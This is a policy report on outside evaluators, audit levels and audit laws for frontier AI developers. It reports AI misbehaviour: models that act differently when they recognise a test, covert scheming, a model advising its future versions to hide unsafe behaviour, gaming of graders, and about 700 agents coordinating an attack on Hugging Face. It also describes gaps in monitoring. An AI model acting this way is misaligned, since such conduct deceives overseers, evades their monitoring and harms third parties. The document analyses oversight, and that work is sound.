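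Krell is right that six evaluators cannot read everything. Anthropic's review in July covered 141,006 test runs. Six evaluators each reading 100 transcripts a day would need 235 working days, or about a year, to read them all. Reading a random sample would not help much either. Only six of the runs contained intrusions, so a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06).

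But Anthropic identified all three affected organisations by the day after it began looking. Six evaluators who can run similar searches across the company's logs could therefore check a lot of activity, and might find incidents that sixty would miss if they saw only what the company selected. For finding incidents that left a record, the freedom to search probably matters more than the number of evaluators. Krell's objection seems stronger for checking whether managers respond properly to what their staff tell them, which takes much more human time.

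### The other signatories

It is much less clear what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have done to carry out the Accord. Google and Meta took part in the February and March study by METR, which prepared a private report for each company and let the companies approve which non-public information it could disclose. But the study took place months before the Accord, so it provides little evidence of what the Accord has changed.

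Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each company's technology. The public has no easy way to check whether that confidence is justified. A company could apparently meet the commitment by hiring an evaluator for a short, narrow review and sending the results to its board. It could also be undergoing a thorough review without announcing it.

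### What evaluators have published

The most substantial result so far comes from a study METR began before Amodei's pledge. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

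Access to unreleased models made a difference. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, using a measure that combines many test results. METR's estimate, which included newer internal models, was 1.9 times. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

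The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The researchers could still share their main conclusions about risk, and they included a table of which important evidence they could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

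An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic got this trade-off right without seeing what it removed. METR's conclusions still deserve more trust than Anthropic's own assurances would, because METR has shown that it will disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR extensive access again three months later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

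The summer pilot at OpenAI is more relevant to incidents. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a short summary on 22 October, more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

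None of these reports disclosed a previously unknown incident, and none came from the new programmes. McCandlish describes METR's November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluations, and the OpenAI pilot finished a month before Altman's pledge. Neither programme appears to have produced a report by early December, and Transluce was only due to start that month.

### If a company withdraws access

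A company that has invited an evaluator can also ask her to leave. The Accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking any law. Transluce's published terms do not cover an early end to its pilot, but they do cover disagreements over access. Transluce can take these to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. If OpenAI stopped cooperating altogether, Transluce could probably do no more than tell the public, and OpenAI might still insist on redactions to anything Transluce had already found.

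Bad publicity would hurt a company that had just promised openness. It would particularly embarrass Anthropic, which had offered evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last four months and six weeks respectively, so it could decline to renew them, which would attract less attention than expelling the evaluators.

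State law might give these promises some force. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a company that wrote evaluators' access into its framework could break the law by revoking that access. But it could presumably amend the framework first. A state could also argue that a company had misled the public by promising access that it never gave. Nobody seems to have tested either argument in court.

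The greatest danger is that a company will end access just as the evaluators are about to find something serious. A company with little to hide has less reason to remove them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation that would include embedded evaluators, and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise.

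## The case for access required by law

A company that knows it has a problem can decline to invite evaluators, give them a narrow task that avoids the problem, or let their agreement expire. Voluntary access therefore works worst at the companies that outsiders most need to examine. Advocates of access required by law begin with this weakness. Several legislatures have begun to address it, though no American law will require a frontier developer to undergo an audit before 2028.

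### What a law would add

Customers can learn little from an AI company's refusal to admit evaluators, because all AI companies have trade secrets and so nearly always have an innocent reason to refuse. Without such reasons, and if customers knew what access each company had allowed, a refusal could in theory be revealing enough on its own. Once the safest companies admitted evaluators, customers might suspect the rest, and a middling company would then open up too, so that nobody mistook it for the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. But outsiders also know little about what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have done since they signed the White House Accord, so those companies lose little by staying silent.

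A law would also spread the cost of providing access among developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the least responsible. An executive who favours openness can justify the expense more easily when her competitors face it too.

A legal duty to grant access would also strengthen evaluators' position. METR has criticised Anthropic and kept its access, but another company might be less tolerant, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften her report. If the law required access, the company could perhaps replace her, but it could not go without an evaluator. Legal powers can also bring out facts that a request does not. The public learned of OpenAI's 80 or so incidents only after California subpoenaed the company.

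### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

The most detailed plan for such audits is the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Several of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more business if audits became standard.

They want auditors to examine the whole company and not only its best-known model. An audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for example by criminals
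- behaviour that the developer did not intend
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence

For each, the auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how managers make decisions.

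The scope is this broad because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. She might test a well-behaved public product while a riskier model runs internally, or approve safeguards that an engineer loosens the following week. An audit of Anthropic's public models alone would have missed its three intrusions.

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

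| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Black-box access to several versions, with their written reasoning and with safety filters on or off | Some access to internal workings; samples of training and testing logs | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of model weights and training data |
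| Access to the company | Selected documents and key staff | Decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Several independent audit teams with full access; unannounced inspections |
| What it can detect | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Carelessness, and selective reporting of test results | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
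| What it can miss | Differences between paperwork and practice | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible from | Already feasible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

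OpenAI's message board of May 2026 shows how the levels of access differ. A Level 1 auditor, testing the model from outside, would almost certainly have missed it. A Level 2 auditor might have found it if her sample of logs included the right training run, or if she interviewed someone from the team that had noticed it. A Level 3 auditor could have read that team's messages about safety, so she would have had a good chance of finding the board even if her own monitoring had failed. Level 4 access would have mattered if OpenAI had tried to hide the board, but there is no evidence that it did.

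The plan would take effect gradually, with every frontier developer starting at Level 1 and the leading companies soon moving to Level 2. The leading group might, for example, be the companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. These companies would also pilot Level 3 and later Level 4. The dates for these two levels depended on large investments beginning soon after January 2026, so they may already be too optimistic.

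Auditors would also check some things more often than others. They would review slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. Software would monitor whatever changes daily. A favourable finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst.

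Current practice is still near the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first Level 1 audits. METR's newer arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to Level 2, and its ongoing presence resembles Level 3, but METR can't see the design of the models. OpenAI's agreements are probably between Levels 1 and 2.

The proposal is cautious about a legal mandate, which it says would guard against the market failing to make companies safe but could burden developers without enough benefit in return. It recommends that governments start by refusing to buy AI for fields such as health and defence unless the developer has passed an audit. It also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the American board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. A developer that sells nothing to governments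 could ignore the purchasing rule, so there is still a case for a general legal duty.

### What the laws and bills demand

Laws in this field can do different things. A duty to be audited makes it illegal for a developer to refuse. A register of auditors regulates the people who sell audits but doesn't require developers to buy one. A regulator's right to inspect lets officials examine a model themselves, though they may rarely do so. These are easy to confuse, partly because California's new laws use the term "independent verification organisation" for a voluntary credential, while the main federal bill uses it for a licensed examiner that the largest developers would have to hire.

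The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A duty to be audited | A register of auditors and a voluntary credential | Duties to publish and report, but no audit | A duty to be audited | A regulator's right to inspect |
| Status | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | Law | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | Bill in committee | In force |
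| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Mainly developers above the same two thresholds | Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold that also meet tests of revenue and AI spending | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Checked against | The Act and the company's own safety framework | Whichever law the audit concerns | No audit | The company's own framework; for the largest, also whether its safeguards are adequate | The AI Act |
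| From when | 1 January 2028 | Registration from 1 January 2029, though the governor has brought some deadlines forward | No audit | One year after enactment; for the largest, also one year after a verifier with capacity gets a licence | 2 August 2026 |
| Access | The Act sets access rules for auditors | No new right of access | No new right of access for auditors | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Documents, and the model itself, including source code |
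| Maximum penalty for a developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None for declining an audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's audit duty is the only one of these that is already law. Each year a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The company's framework must cover risks from internal use of its models, among other subjects, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This is valuable because many of the incidents of 2026 began in training, tests or internal use.

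But the company writes the framework itself, so a developer that promised only to "consider" monitoring its training runs might pass its audit without monitoring any, while one that promised to monitor every run could fail. An annual audit can also miss problems that develop quickly. About two months passed between the first notes on OpenAI's message board and the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor who came once a year would most likely have arrived too early or too late.

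California does not require AI developers to buy audits. Under SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, auditors will have to register, keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid conflicts of interest, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The register would probably not cover METR's present work at Anthropic, because the purpose of that work is not to check compliance with state law. California may go further, since on 18 September Newsom ordered faster implementation and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at frontier developers.

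An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but the final version relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go furthest. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether it had followed its own rules.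 The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not withhold a bad report from the government.

The FRONTIER Act also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's SB 53, because it counts loss of control of a model even if nobody dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it after having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. The Commerce Department could then have ordered an extra assessment.

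None of this is law. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with six sponsors including himself, three Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees that day and lists no later step. In late November, the lawyer Jonathan Tam wrote in *United States* that the federal proposals had yet to become law. Like the whistleblower bill, H.R. 9925 will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

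The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough or it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. But the Act's powers mainly concern models on the European market. It is doubtful whether they cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices, and they do not provide for officials to work inside the company as bank examiners do.

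The penalties differ widely. For a company with $20 billion of annual revenue, the largest Illinois fine for a single violation would be $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue. One violation of the FRONTIER Act that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 1.8%, and the European maximum would be $600 million, or 3%.

### What happened with bank examiners

American bank supervision is the usual model for compulsory access, and Amodei has also used the comparison. Examiners work at the largest banks all year and have the legal power to inspect their books. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a dedicated team of Federal Reserve supervisors with the same power. The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after the failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

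The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly. In late 2021 supervisors found serious weaknesses in how the bank planned for sudden withdrawals, but they still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. In August 2022 they downgraded its management and began to prepare an informal enforcement agreement. They still had not finished it seven months later, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. At that point the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

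Barr's review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. Staff told the reviewers that a policy change had put them under pressure to gather more evidence before acting and to reduce the burden on banks.

This case shows the risk of relying on access alone. The supervisors could see the books and ask any question, but they responded to each fault with a long correspondence. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they saw the message board and let the evaluation continue. An outside evaluator in their position might have done the same.

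The case does not show that compulsory access is useless, because outsiders hear about the banks that supervisors failed to save but seldom about those that quietly repaired a fault after an examination. Bank supervisors also have to keep their findings secret, partly because a published warning could start a run on the bank. AI companies do not face such runs, so an auditor can usually publish a general warning about an AI company if she leaves out details that would help attackers.

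The FRONTIER Act would set shorter deadlines. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

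But these two procedures leave a gap. The bill fines a company for refusing access or failing to send its response, but does not clearly fine it for leaving a fault unrepaired. The emergency power applies only if there is a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. Suppose a verifier found a training run without monitoring, as happened at OpenAI. The company could reply on time that it planned to fix this next year. The verifier would call the reply inadequate, and it isn't clear what would happen next. Silicon Valley Bank was in a similar position in its last months. A fixed deadline for repairs, with daily fines after it, would improve the bill more than additional access would.

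### Cost, delay and secrets

Audit fees would be small for the companies concerned, although developers and their allies object that compulsory audits would be expensive. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's test for "very large" would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a $5 million audit would add only 0.15%. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. It also supports the federal bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect audits to ruin it, though a large company may also like rules that its smaller rivals will find harder to meet.

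The larger burden is on engineers and safety staff, who would have to spend time answering questions when they could be working on the problems themselves. Audits could also slow releases, but neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act makes a company wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model. Under the bill, the government could stop a release only through an emergency order. This minimises delay, but it also means a company could release a dangerous model months before its next audit report.

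Leaks are a more serious worry. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and every outsider with access is another person to bribe or hack. A company that invites outsiders in can choose people it trusts, but a law may force it to admit others.

Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors rarely need to take anything away. They can work on the company's own computers, and different auditors can see different secrets, as happens when companies examine each other before a merger. The FRONTIER Act would let developers insist on reading rooms and forbid note-taking. Brundage and colleagues also describe software that lets evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Anthropic and the British AISI have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Some risk of leaks will probably always remain,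 but it has to be compared with the existing risk from the company's own employees, who far outnumber its auditors.

### Too few auditors, and no settled standards

Few people can do this work. METR has six people at Anthropic, and many of the other experts work for the developers or own shares in them. A law that suddenly required dozens of deep audits could therefore produce many bad ones. Brundage and colleagues share this concern, and suggest training academics and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology or computer security.

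The laws also give developers time to comply. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. Tying the deadline to licensing is sensible, but it also means that a slow licensing office could postpone the duty indefinitely.

Setting standards is a harder problem. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), policymakers risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they wait. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without specifying a level of safety, so auditors have little to measure the company against except its own promises.

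The FRONTIER Act tries to set a real standard and shows how difficult that is. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so on a simple reading it would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly because the benefits would go largely to the company and its customers, while anyone might suffer the damage. The verifier would also have to estimate the probability of damage, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

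Standards can still improve through use. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the goals of auditing general and lasting while its methods change with the technology, because AI can change within months and traditional standards take years to update. Auditors need little or no theory of catastrophic risk to examine the kind of incident that occurred in 2026. They can ask whether the company monitored every run in which a model had tools, and whether anyone read the alerts.

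### False reassurance

A bad audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the company collapsed, and the German payments company Wirecard also had audited accounts that turned out to be false. The public tends to think an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less.

The levels in "Frontier AI Auditing" would help only if companies and journalists reported them along with the results. Readers could then see that a Level 1 audit had lasted three weeks and relied on unverified company documents. The danger grows when an audit also brings legal benefits. Mondaq notes that under one of California's new laws an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, which gives the company a reason to look for an undemanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from liability in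 return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Government power and moving abroad

Compulsory access also gives the state power over a technology that it might like to control. An official could use an inspection to learn a company's secrets or punish a political opponent, and the commerce secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model would be tempting to misuse. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and state what the company must do to have it lifted, which should make misuse easier to challenge. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine companies while the government sets minimum standards and punishes negligence, so that no single institution controls everything. Private auditors can come under pressure too, but an official would find it harder to pressure several of them than to give an order to his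 own staff.

The risk that companies will move the work to a country with weaker rules is limited. The American state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in the state, wherever its offices are, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out. The EU's rules also depend on where models are offered. To avoid these rules, a developer would have to give up its American and European customers, and few could afford to.

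The objection has more force for models that a company never sells. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating in November whether to keep future models for internal use only. A developer could train such a model abroad and have no users for it in Illinois or Europe, although its other products might still bring the company under the law. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, but an American verifier would struggle to inspect a data centre in a country that opposed the inspection. Governments would need agreements with each other to close this gap, and none of the laws in the table provides one.

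## How much an outside evaluator needs to see

Someone has to decide what outside evaluators may see, whether a company invites them or the law requires an audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code does not specify what this means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time.

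Developers have real reasons to limit what evaluators see, so it helps to know which kind of access reveals which kind of danger. The table lists kinds of access, from the model's answers, which any customer can see, to the people who built the model.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can examine | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's answers and actions in tests | Dangerous abilities, and bad behaviour that the model does not hide during a test |
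| Internal workings | The numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Signs of lying, of recognising a test or of a hidden aim |
| Checkpoints and training data | Earlier versions of the model, its training tasks and their scores | When a behaviour appeared, and what may have rewarded it |
| Transcripts and monitoring records | What agents did in training, tests and internal use, and which alerts went off | Incidents that have already happened, including ones nobody noticed |
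| Documents | Policies, incident reports, emails and minutes | Broken promises, and warnings that managers overruled |
| Staff | The memories and opinions of the people who did the work | Problems nobody wrote down, and where to look in the records |

### Outputs, and models that recognise a test

Black-box access works well for showing that a model can do something, such as break into a test network, because the evaluator can observe it succeed. Such access works much less well for showing that a model is safe, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

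In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tested several models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training meant to prevent this cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

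This warning looks justified. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested at a rate of 1 to 2%, compared with 20.6% for some experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it. Some of the good behaviour in tests was therefore apparently a response to being tested.

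By early 2026 the problem had undermined at least one outside assessment. Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's system card, Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two ways a model that can tell it is being tested could cause harm. A model might deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that the company releases it with too few safeguards. Or it might seem cooperative in testing, receive wide permissions as a result, and then behave differently in use.

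An evaluator can learn more from a model's outputs if she also sees its written reasoning, which may include a remark that it is probably being tested. OpenAI's 2025 results depended on researchers being able to read and trust this reasoning. That will become harder if developers adopt designs in which models write down less of their thinking, as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October feared.

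### Internal workings

A language model computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. An evaluator with white-box access can read these numbers and train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in them. If the numbers tend to differ between lies and honest answers, a probe may catch a lie that reads like an honest answer.

The best-known evidence that deep access helps comes from an "auditing game" in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho cite the game among studies that treat detecting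 deception as a question of access.

This result supports deep access but gives little evidence about which part of that access mattered. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the outcome of a game with only four teams also depends a lot on skill and luck. Later work has found smaller benefits. In a 2026 comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, lie detectors with white-box access did only slightly better than those without it.

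### What an auditor can use in place of access

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with little access to a model could make up for it with more data or computing power. They measured data by the number of queries she could send the model or the number of transcripts she had, and computing power by the size of her probe. They trained probes for three auditing tasks, using many combinations of access, data and computing power, and ran each combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence in the answer, and then its internal layers, starting with the one closest to the output.

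In the fairness task, the auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, each of which answers yes or no from five numbers. More queries cut the average error (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference in outputs, which an auditor can measure by collecting enough outputs.

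In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input from the one the auditor sent and passes off the result as the real answer. The researchers used another 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a random dishonest response than to a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

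With only the yes-or-no answer, the probes scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had, because a bare "yes" contains no trace of the input it came from. On average, access to the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08, access to the layer closest to the output by 0.06, and access to the layer closest to the input by 0.05. A developer would find it harder to fake a series of internal layers than to change one answer.

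The third task, lie detection, used four real, openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from an existing collection in which a model was told to deceive and then gave a wrong answer about a statement it normally judged correctly. The table gives average scores, and the top left figure was calculated from the others.

| | Without internal layers | With one internal layer |
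|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor without access to internal layers needed thirty times as many transcripts to do almost as well as one who could see a single layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These numbers suggest that a developer that refuses to open its whole model could instead show an auditor one layer, or give her far more transcripts, and she would lose little. Such arrangements might also let many independent auditors do useful work from outside, while only a few could ever work inside a company. But how much access an auditor needs depends on the model. The probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral when given only the reply text, so a rule based on Gemma would give an auditor of the Mistral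 model too little access.

Two limitations weigh against writing these figures into law. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers that have little in common with a frontier model. The researchers' charts of how the resources trade off also show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, and a real auditor could not tell which run that was.

The lie detectors also did badly on kinds of lie they had not seen. With all the data and access available, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies worse, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie, probably because the probes had adapted too closely to the lies they were trained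 on. An evaluator at a frontier developer is mostly looking for deception that nobody has catalogued, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to her prospects than the score on familiar lies.

The experiment also covers only access to the model itself. Goyal and colleagues mention logs and documentation as resources that others could add. These mattered more in 2026, because the evidence of Anthropic's three intrusions was in transcripts.

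### Checkpoints and training data

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research has argued for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders also examine versions from earlier in training. It concedes that these assessments are worthwhile only if scheming, its word for a model covertly working against its developers, is easier to detect during training than at the end. Apollo thinks this is likely, but is very uncertain.

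OpenAI has published an example that supports Apollo's case. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An evaluator who received only the finished model might find no such instructions. Training might have removed the habit, or the model might have become better at concealing it, and earlier checkpoints could help her tell which had happened.

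A series of checkpoints can also show a trend that no single version could reveal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

Training data can help explain such a trend. An evaluator could search it for tasks that rewarded cheating and count how often the model had cheated successfully. She could then ask the developer to train a version without those tasks and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would be the most convincing test of a cause, but it could be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

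### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation that METR and Redwood Research carried out after the attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn from transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
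- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the nature of the hacking test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May. The researchers could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the attack or what it planned to change.

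The original plan was for two days on site. The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted gaps in this set, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. This selection was much better because a search for known signs of an attack can miss agents that did something unexpected. METR says each return visit substantially deepened the researchers' understanding, and they revised their report considerably.

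The evaluators also checked whether their transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from a separate copy of the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but because some pieces were missing, they could see only a little over 90% of the activity. An evaluator with only one set of records cannot make this check and has to trust the company's selection.

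The amount of material was a greater problem than the gaps. Many transcripts ran to millions of word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The three therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis but made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and so to describe malicious acts too charitably.

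The AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had. They think an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help. Using another developer's model might have reduced the risk of being lied to, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product read its transcripts.

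#### What the investigation established

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model.

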